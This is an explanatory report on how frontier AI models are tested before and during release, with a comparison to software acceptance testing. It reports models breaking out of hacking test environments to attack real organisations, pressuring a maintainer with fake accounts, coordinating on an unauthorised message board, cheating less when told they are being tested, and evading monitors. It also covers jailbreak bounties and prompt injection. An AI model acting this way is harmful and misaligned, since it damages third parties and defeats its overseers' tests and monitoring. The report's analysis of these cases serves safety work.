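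Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model misbehaves. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 100 times as likely to give an answer, that answer counts as one hundredth. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and they typically needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would have by repeatedly sampling the original model. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most frontier models. The experiments also covered only single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering, and relied on an AI judge to decide which answers were harmful.

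*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model behaves in rare, extreme ways, using only prompts and the model's answers. The researchers start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme behaviour, generate similar ones and repeat. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers.

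However, a computer assembles these prompts from fragments of text, and real users would write very different ones. Eshra and colleagues present the results as a common standard for comparing models and say explicitly that the results don't estimate failure rates in deployment. They also explain that ordinary stress tests can't estimate those rates, because searching for failures shows where a model fails but not how likely those failures are.

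Another approach is to make the model itself easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) splits training tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment, and trains the model so that forecasts of its worst cases are more accurate. This could help a developer decide whether to release a model, though a predictable model can still be dangerous.

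### Replaying old conversations

The accuracy of the forecasts depends on the questions used to make them. Developers with an existing product have a very good source of realistic questions in the conversations people had with the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses them. The company removes identifying information, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model, which OpenAI can check after release.

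OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts before release, then revised them after release but before looking at the results they were trying to predict. The paper reports a median error across the releases of a factor of 1.5, which would mean, for example, forecasting 15 incidents per 100,000 messages when the true number was 10.

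When a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. Compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Many rates had barely changed, which made that assumption hard to beat. Replay did better in eight of the 11 categories with large changes.

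The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and calculate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to about a factor of 2.5. That is encouraging, because OpenAI can fix its simulation more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

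Replay is still sampling, so it can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. New kinds of failure are harder to detect than the rule of three implies. OpenAI assumed that its automated audit would reliably notice a new problem only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 samples, and allowing for up to ten new types of failure, the detection threshold was about 1 in 35,000, compared with roughly 1 in 230,000 under the rule of three.

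The method also grades only one reply at a time, so it can't show whether the new model gradually misleads a user. The ChatGPT study excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities the old model lacked. But replayed conversations look like ordinary use, so the model is less likely to detect a test and change its behaviour.

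For agents, OpenAI also has to simulate the tools, because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm OpenAI is trying to predict. It uses another model to imitate the tools' responses. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outsiders can try a weaker version with public data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to WildChat in 2023 and 2024. On average, its forecasts were within about a factor of three of the real rates. However, the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most related to agents than for the rest, probably because people rarely used chatbots for agent tasks then.

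### Releasing in stages

A developer can also keep testing while it releases the model, starting with a small share of users and adding more only if the results are good. For example, OpenAI opened Astra to a limited number of organisations before its paying users. To work as a statistical test, a staged release needs a stopping rule, set in advance, that defines what result will halt the expansion. If a developer wants 95% confidence that a certain failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, it could require 300,000 conversations without that failure before moving to the next stage.

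The developer has to follow the rule even when a test turns up a failure. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000. The model has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 conversations without a failure. But if the developer dismisses each failure as a fluke and starts counting again with the same model, the model has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

Even a small test group can produce enough conversations quickly. If 1% of a billion weekly users had one conversation each per week, they would produce 300,000 in about five hours. The developer would still have to recognise the failures among them, and harms that take weeks to build up would not show in five hours, or even in the few days between Astra's stages. Expanding slowly limits how many people are exposed in the meantime, but only if the developer waits long enough to learn from the people already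 using the model.

Jones and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using their forecasts during a release to estimate from live traffic how much longer it can continue at low risk. This would give a warning before the first serious failure and would rely less on new questions resembling old ones. When OpenAI uses Astra internally, its monitoring system alerts staff, who can stop the model's work "as appropriate". Staff therefore use their own judgement, whereas a statistical stopping rule would commit the company to a threshold before anyone knew the results.

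## Stress tests and their limits

Feedback forms record what happened to people who used a model normally, whereas stress testers deliberately look for failures. A small team of testers can therefore find a failure that thousands of ordinary users would probably never encounter.

### How a stress test works

For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bug bounty that Anthropic used to test whether people could get past filters it had built to screen both what users asked Claude and what Claude answered.

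Testers first choose a harm to test for. Anthropic chose help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers must then define failure precisely enough for two graders to agree on it. Anthropic wrote ten questions that Claude should refuse and looked for a "universal jailbreak", a single approach that would get detailed answers to all of them. Someone who extracted one partial answer had found a weakness but not a universal jailbreak. A looser definition would have produced more failures from the same attempts, which is one reason success rates from different companies are hard to compare.

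The next decision is whether the safeguards should be on or off. Anthropic left them on because it was testing them.

The developer then needs attackers, and many campaigns use both human specialists and automated attackers, which are usually other AI models. Anthropic invited people to take part and offered up to $15,000. Human specialists can invent new approaches and tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous. Automated attackers can make thousands of attempts overnight and repeat them on the next version of the model.

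Testers should record every attempt, including the failures, along with the exact version of the model and its safeguards. Without the failures, nobody can calculate a success rate. People or AI models then grade the answers against the definition. Grading can be difficult in a field like biology, where a fluent set of instructions may contain an error that makes it useless.

Finally, the developer tries to fix the weakness and tests again. The new test has to include different attacks as well as the old one, because the repair may have blocked one wording without fixing the underlying weakness. The developer also has to check that the model still answers harmless questions. Anthropic's first filters blocked too many of those and were expensive to run, so the company revised them before its next test.

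### Testing abilities and testing safeguards

Testers try a model without safeguards to measure what it can do, such as breaking into a computer network, and with safeguards to measure whether a user could get it to do that. A developer needs both results, because a model with a dangerous ability may be acceptable behind strong safeguards, and weak safeguards matter less on a model that can't do much damage. OpenAI provided versions of GPT-5 with and without safety mitigations to outside organisations in cybersecurity and biosafety.

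Test results about a model's safeguards are easy to confuse with results about its capabilities. GPT-6 Astra's safeguards refused forbidden cyber requests at a high rate, but the model was rated "Critical" because of what it could do. Refusals can also hide an ability, as in Astra's biology test.

Testers can also look for harmful behaviour that no user has asked for, such as a model deceiving the person it works for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, regards this as a much harder scientific problem than measuring a model's abilities. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that testers must establish whether a model *will* misbehave when it gets the chance, rather than whether it can.

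### Three campaigns

In Anthropic's invited bug bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the filters over two months, and none found a universal jailbreak.

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic put a revised version online for anyone to attack. This time there were eight questions, arranged as levels. The company counted 339 participants and estimated that they spent a combined 3,700 hours. Four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

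The two campaigns took a similar amount of time but had different results. They were not a controlled comparison, since the public faced fewer questions and a version of the filters that refused less. But a reader who had seen only the first result might reasonably have concluded that the approach was nearly unbreakable, and a week of public testing showed that it wasn't. The filters were still useful, since most people who tried to beat them failed, and Anthropic learned about the successful attacks through a competition rather than through criminal misuse.

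OpenAI's campaign for GPT-5 later that year was larger. According to the model's system card, more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 9,000 hours on it in total. Their many assignments included comparing answers about violent attacks. In another exercise, two outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable, and OpenAI changed the product before release to address them.

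The total of 9,000 hours is less informative than it sounds because it combines work on different harms by people with different skills, some of whom were not trying to break anything. The two-week exercise is more informative because it links a particular group of attackers to a list of faults and a repair.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that a safeguard has a weakness, but an attack can fail because the safeguard is strong or because the attacker was inexperienced, ran out of time or had poor tools. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. How reassuring this is depends on who tested the model, for how long and with what help.

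AISI's testers found some way past every system they examined, so the effort required can be a better measure than a simple pass. They needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. That was progress, because a casual criminal may give up after an hour, but a determined attacker can spend far longer than an afternoon. Some testers told Axios that their time with new models had shrunk from weeks to days.

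Testers can't calculate an upper bound on risk from hours of attack the way they can from random conversations, because attackers learn from each attempt and share what they find, which changes their chance of success. After release, one person can publish a method that thousands of others copy.

A weak harness can hide what a model can do, and tests can be too easy to show where its abilities end. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some that METR had never seen a public model solve, and METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from the tasks alone. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but had to base this judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

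Harder tests are expensive. The company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

### Tests that reached real systems

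To measure a model's hacking ability, testers switch off its safeguards and tell it to attack a target that is supposed to be simulated. In 2026 several models got out of the simulation, or were never properly inside one, and attacked real organisations.

| Who ran the test environment | Model | How it reached the internet | What it did there |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model | Escaped through an unknown software flaw | Broke into Hugging Face |
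| Irregular, for Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Connection left open by mistake | Broke into other parties' systems |
| Irregular, for Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Connection left open by mistake | Took data from a real company and deleted records |
| Irregular, for Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Connection left open by mistake | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems |
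| Irregular, for Anthropic | Internal research model | Connection left open by mistake | Broke into a company, then stopped |
| Irregular, for OpenAI | OpenAI models | Connection left open by mistake | Broke into a real website |
| AISI | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI allowed access | Took unauthorised actions involving outside people and services |

In July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, noticed an intrusion and announced that an AI agent was responsible, without knowing whose. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the AI system had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to a test they were taking, according to Freedman and Hadfield's *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately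 reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research group, later investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack for days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases from 141,006 test runs. The company missed a fourth case, from January, until August, when it was collecting records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious. The two affected companies it managed to reach in July had not noticed the attacks.

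All four incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The instructions falsely stated that Claude had no internet access, and they set no limits on where it could search. Opus 4.7 went after a real company that happened to share a name with its fictional target. In Irregular's work for OpenAI, a model attacked a website whose address happened to match the name of its fictional target.

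AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. Its instructions named the networks the models could attack but, as OpenAI (2026) pointed out, did not explain how they could use the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) concluded that this caused no real-world harm but was still serious. Its staff noticed unusual data transfers three days after the tests began and contained the activity in about an hour.

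The set-ups had failed through fairly ordinary mistakes. Someone left a connection open without anyone checking it, and in Anthropic's case there was too little live monitoring to catch what followed. In the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, the models got past a barrier that was in place. A company can use a checklist to catch open connections, but it can't be sure that it has fixed every unknown flaw in its software.

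Anthropic also changed its explanation of its models' conduct. In July it treated the incidents mainly as an operational failure, because Claude had been told that nothing around it was real. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet but kept finding reasons to dismiss it. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs of reality, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but largely carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

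Anthropic had not seen signs of misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release checks. It had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The company has now added such a test, though it expects other gaps to remain.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. The company added an automated monitor that blocks attempted escapes, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation.

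Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices. Test environments have no internet connection by default, and testers must verify this before each evaluation. They should first let the model look for weaknesses in the test environment, under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. They also have to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody leaves a connection open. "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and would give the model a reason to doubt whatever it finds.

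AISI also paused its most dangerous hacking tests. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed its test design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of the work. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access and stopping conditions with outside testers. For its own research systems, it planned stricter network controls, regular automated security testing and closer monitoring of models' written reasoning.

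Several of these measures make the tests less realistic. A human attacker would have internet access, and a model tested without it may appear less capable than it is. The testers have accepted less realism in most cases, which seems right after a summer in which the tests were a source of attacks.

The incidents also cast doubt on whether testing just before public release is early enough. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with bad aims could do harm earlier, during training or internal tests. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "very low". In September it raised that rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

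### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the results may not show how it will behave with customers, which is what the developer wants to know. Longer testing and better attackers don't solve this problem.

A model that believes it is being tested might behave better because it has learned that testers reward good conduct. It might also act recklessly because it assumes that nobody real can get hurt, as Mythos 5's written reasoning suggested during the incidents. In tests of ability, it might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI let some outside testers of GPT-5 read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, partly so they could look for sandbagging.

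On December 2, 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) with an accompanying technical report. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

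That means the thought came up in nearly every run of that test, so good behaviour there is weaker evidence than it would be from a model that never raised the possibility. But considering a possibility is different from believing it, and the figure doesn't show that the thought changed what the model did. The figure also comes from one test of an unreleased version, and test scenarios often contain odd details that would make a careful human suspicious too.

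It also doesn't show how often the model wonders in ordinary use whether it is being tested. If Mythos 5.2 wonders about this as often when fixing a customer's software as it does in tests, its suspicion doesn't distinguish tests from real work, and its test results may carry over quite well. Testers have more reason to worry if it hardly ever wonders about this with customers.

Other published figures measure different things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that the earlier Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 29%,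 43% and 96% figures therefore don't show a trend.

The 43% figure is closer to what a reader needs because it concerns choices. However, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that Anthropic had given little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic asks its models to act the same whether or not they think they are being tested. A model that did so could recognize every test without distorting the results.

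Researchers can measure how signs of a test affect a model's behaviour by running the same task twice and changing only those signs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) did this with a task designed to tempt a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice called it very tentative. It also measured what happens when a model is told about a test, which may differ from what happens when the model works it out. Still, a fall from 34% to 7% is large enough to change the verdict on a model, and a system card could include this kind of result.

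The reason for the improvement in Anthropic's newer models is similarly uncertain. The company built a simulated version of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The technology site XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Better training may well explain part of the change, but a test that the models can recognise is a poor way to measure how much.

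A model's awareness that it is being tested gives a developer more reason to doubt a good result than to dismiss a bad one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises against excusing bad behaviour in a simulation on the grounds that the model knew it was harmless. In AISI's reconstructions of its own incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

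Testers mostly learn about a model's suspicions by reading its reasoning, and this source may become less useful. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models conceal their reasoning unprompted.

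Monitoring only a model's actions also has limits. AISI asked models to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the most weakly protected environment, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

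## How the test phase compares with software user-acceptance testing

User-acceptance testing (UAT) is the last test of ordinary business software before it goes live. The customer or its users check the software against agreed criteria, then accept or reject it. A frontier model's test phase also comes at the end of development and involves users, but those users can't reject the model for everyone else, and nobody has a complete list of what it should do.

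### How user-acceptance testing works

Suppose an employer orders a new payroll system. By the time user-acceptance testing (UAT) starts, the supplier has checked that the parts work and fit together. The employer's testers then ask, in the words of the University of Notre Dame's *User Acceptance Testing (UAT)*, "Does this solution work for the business?", and the answer can be no even if the system has passed every technical test.

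The employer starts with a written requirement, such as "the system deducts the correct income tax". It then needs acceptance criteria, which the International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *Certified Tester Specialist Syllabus Foundation Level Acceptance Testing* (2019) describes as measurable statements that are either true or false. One criterion could be that the system's tax figures for 500 sample payslips match the payroll office's hand-calculated figures to the penny. If a criterion is vague, testers have to guess what the employer wants and may run the wrong tests.

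Testers write test cases from the criterion. Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the international standard for software testing, these specify the data, the steps and the expected result. If the tax is 20% of monthly pay above £1,000, one case would be to run the payroll for an employee who earns £2,500 and check that the tax is £300. Good testers also test where the rule changes, so they would try £999 and £1,000, for which the tax is nothing, and £1,001, for which it is 20 pence. They would include people who joined halfway through the month or whose last payslip was wrong.

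ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024) says the intended users should ideally run the tests. Here they are the payroll clerks, who work on a copy of the live system. They compare each result with the expected one and record any fault and its severity in a defect log. After the supplier fixes a fault, the clerks rerun the failed case (confirmation testing) and other cases to check that the repair hasn't broken something else (regression testing).

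Finally, the employer decides whether to accept the system. It may have agreed to tolerate ten minor defects, such as misaligned text, but no tax errors. If the system misses that standard, the employer can reject it or accept it on agreed conditions. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2018) uses the term "contractual acceptance testing" for tests whose criteria come from the contract. The result of such a test may also determine whether the supplier gets paid.

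### Alpha and beta testing

Software makers that sell to many customers often use alpha and beta tests. Software Testing Help's *Software Testing terms complete glossary* defines alpha testing as testing by potential users or an independent team, at the developer's site but outside the development organisation. In other definitions, the developer's own staff do the testing. In a beta test, existing or potential customers use the product at their own locations, for their own work.

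Beta testers follow no set procedure, and the only record of their testing is usually the defects they found. They use the product on their own equipment and in ways the developer may not have thought of, so they can find defects that all the earlier tests missed. But they may never use some functions, and the developer often can't tell which. ISTQB advises against relying on beta testing alone because it is "not systematic or measurable".

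ISTQB lists alpha and beta testing alongside UAT as forms of acceptance testing, so a company can correctly call its beta test an acceptance test. But readers still need to know whether the testers could reject the product. By these definitions, the opt-in "alpha" phase that OpenAI proposed after the GPT-4o episode would be closer to a beta test, since volunteers would use the model in their own locations rather than at OpenAI.

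### A payroll system and a chatbot

Now suppose the product is a general chatbot, and a user asks how to reply to a manager who wants them to work all weekend without pay. Thousands of answers would be acceptable, from a polite refusal to a request for time off in exchange, and the best one may depend on something the user hasn't mentioned. The developer can't do what the payroll office did and write out the correct answer in advance, either for this question or for most others people will ask.

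A chatbot developer can write criteria for narrower properties, such as refusing certain requests or scoring below some level on a test for flattery. The developer usually also chooses the test messages, grading method and pass mark. The criteria can leave gaps, as OpenAI's did for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. In user-acceptance testing, testers are supposed to record which test cases cover each requirement. With such a record, OpenAI would have seen that its Model Spec contained a requirement that no test covered.

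| | UAT of a payroll system | Beta test of ordinary software | Test phase of a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Written requirements | The developer's requirements, which testers may never see | A statement of intended behaviour, but no complete list of correct answers |
| Pass mark | Correct tax on all 500 payslips | Usually none for the testers to apply | The developer's own thresholds for some risks |
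| Who tests | The employer's payroll staff | Existing or potential customers | Staff, experts, customers and ordinary users |
| Who can refuse | The employer | The developer | The developer |
| Repeatability | The same payslip gives the same result | Low, since testers follow no script | The same question can give different answers |
| Range of inputs | Pay records that follow known rules | Whatever the testers happen to do | Almost anything a person can type or upload |
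| Changes after release | The employer can retest before it relies on an update | The developer issues fixes | The developer can change the model for everyone at once |
| Who bears the harm | The employer and its employees | Mostly the users | Users, and people who have never used it |

Testing 500 cases can be enough for payroll because the testers use the tax rules to choose cases that cover the range of inputs. The program normally treats a salary of £2,500 in the same way as one of £2,600, so a correct result for one is good evidence about the other. If the employer had instead drawn 500 payslips at random and found no errors, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the error rate, which could still mean 60 wrong payslips a month for a company with 10,000 employees.

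Angell and colleagues found that paraphrasing a question can make a chatbot far more likely to give a harmful answer, so a tester who has tried one wording may know little about how the chatbot responds to others.

The lack of repeatability also makes a defect log less useful. If the payroll system gets a payslip wrong and then, after a repair, gets it right, the clerk can usually close the entry. But suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question one time in ten. If the tester asks again after an attempted repair, there is a 90% chance of a safe answer even if the repair did nothing. The tester needs 29 safe answers in a row to bring the chance of accepting a repair that did nothing below 5%, and this covers only one wording of one question.

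Failures also harm different people. Employees whom the payroll system underpays probably had no say in the test, but they know whom to complain to, and their employer chose the system and has to correct the mistake. A chatbot can harm someone with no connection to it, such as the victim of a fraud planned with its help. That person had no representative in the test group and may never find out that a chatbot was involved.

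The part of the AI test phase that involves users is much closer to a beta test than to UAT. Testers use the model as they like, report what they notice, and leave the release decision to the developer. A large customer in a preview can decline to buy the model, and the developer may take that seriously, but the customer can't stop the release. The rest of the test phase, including stress tests for a defined harm and safety tests with a threshold, is far more systematic than an ordinary beta test, but the developer can still overrule whatever the testers conclude.

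### When a buyer can run a real acceptance test

UAT is possible with the same kind of model if the customer wants it for one defined task. Suppose a local council wants a language model to send each incoming letter to one of eight departments. Nearly every letter has a correct answer, so staff can label 1,000 old letters, require the system to get at least 95% of them right, and refuse to buy it if it doesn't.

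The council might add a stricter criterion, that the system must never misdirect a letter about a child in danger. If the 1,000 letters include 60 of these and the system handles them all correctly, it passes, but by the rule of three its true error rate on such letters could still be as high as 5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the council would need about 300 such letters, all handled correctly. An AI system can therefore meet a clear pass mark and still pose a serious risk, which the council could reduce by having a person also check the letters.

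The British government's testing community has adapted this approach in a framework for public bodies that build or buy AI. Boban (2025), in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, asks teams to write down performance targets at the start of a project and measure the system against them later. Testers can be nearly certain that each rule works in a system that follows fixed rules, but when a system has learned from data, they can often say only that it meets the target with a given level of confidence. For open-ended outputs, such as a chatbot's, Boban recommends combining automated scores with people's judgement of whether the answers are correct, relevant and suitable in tone.

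The framework keeps the main parts of UAT. In one made-up set of results, 90% of users complete their task with the AI's help and without errors, and the average rating is 4.2 out of 5. In another, testers log five critical and 12 minor issues. Critical issues should have a fix or an acceptable workaround by the end of testing, and those who govern the project must address or explicitly accept any safety problem. The testers then recommend going ahead, going ahead with conditions, or doing more work. Senior officials at the organisation that will use the system make the decision.

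Boban also adds steps that a payroll system would hardly need. Before the system goes live, an operational test should confirm that staff can override its decisions, reverse them and shut the system down, and should measure how long a shutdown takes. Afterwards, the department should record how often staff overrule the system, since a high rate may mean that it performs badly or that staff don't trust it. The framework is voluntary and departments can adapt it, so it doesn't show how thoroughly any of them test.

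Practice seems to be less developed for testing finished applications than for testing the models themselves. In *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a discussion with Sullivan about lessons from other industries, Amanda Craig Deckard, who works on public policy at Microsoft, described a gap in best practices for testing applications. She pointed to a pilot in Singapore that paired organisations using AI with specialist testers. This could particularly help small businesses, which can't afford to work out their own methods. Microsoft sells AI models and applications, so it has an interest in how much of the testing its customers do, but a model's risks clearly do depend on where people use it.

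Even if a buyer runs its acceptance test well, the result may no longer apply once the supplier changes the model. Boban advises retesting after every change and keeping track of versions so that testers can reproduce faults. The University of Notre Dame has its staff repeat UAT after major vendor updates. Both practices depend on the buyer knowing about the change, and ideally on being able to keep the old version until the new one has passed. The test also covers only the buyer's task. If the council put the same model on its website to answer residents' questions, people could ask it anything, and the council would face most of the developer's difficulty in testing it. The council's decision to reject a model also wouldn't stop others from using it.

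### Independent verification and validation

User-acceptance testing (UAT) lets the customer decide whether to accept a system, but it isn't independent verification. A payroll office testing new software, for example, sees what the system produces but usually not how the supplier built it. The office tests for its own purposes, so it won't check foreign taxes if the employer has no staff abroad. It may accept a system it knows is faulty because it has to switch off the old one next month, and it doesn't normally publish the results. Its tests come close to verifying the supplier's claims about the figures it checks, but other customers can't safely assume that the system will work for them.

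Engineers use a more demanding check, called independent verification and validation (IV&V), where a software error could kill people or destroy a spacecraft. The main standard is IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The first edition, from 1986, covered plans for checking software. The current edition, from August 2025, also covers hardware and whole systems, and its requirements depend on how much integrity a system needs (IEEE, 2025).

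In this tradition, verification means checking that a product meets its requirements, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" more broadly, to mean confirming any claim. UAT is mainly a form of validation and happens at the end of development. IV&V ideally starts when engineers write the requirements, because an error on paper takes less work to correct than one in finished code. IV&V would share one of UAT's difficulties with a general chatbot, because verification in the engineers' sense needs written requirements to check against.

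Independence has three parts, which the space agency defines in NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*.

*Technical independence* means that the verifiers took no part in developing the system and form their own understanding of it. This helps them notice errors that the developers have stopped seeing. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, by a National Academies committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s, says verifiers should also use their own tools. If that is impractical, for instance because a second flight simulator would cost too much, they should first test the shared tool, since a fault in it could hide the same error from both teams.

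*Managerial independence* means that the verifiers belong to a different organisation from the developers and decide for themselves what to examine, how and when. They must also be able to report their findings without the developers' approval.

*Financial independence* means that someone outside the development organisation controls the verifiers' budget. Otherwise, a developer who is running late can spend that money on finishing the product, and even expert verifiers with complete freedom to choose their tests may be unable to finish them.

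An arrangement can be strong in one respect and weak in another. IEEE (2005) rated five common arrangements in an edition of the standard that has since been replaced.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | An outside team that reports to a part of the customer's organisation not involved in development | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
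| Modified | A separate company that takes direction from the same lead organisation as the developers | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate team that works closely with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably people who did not build the product | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working alongside the development team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

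The US Navy used the classical form for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. The National Academies committee was more critical of the modified form than IEEE was, because the same lead organisation funds both the verifiers and the developers. The word "embedded" can also cause confusion, because in AI it usually describes an outside evaluator with employee-like access to a developer, while IEEE uses it for checking by the developer's own employees, the least independent of the five arrangements.

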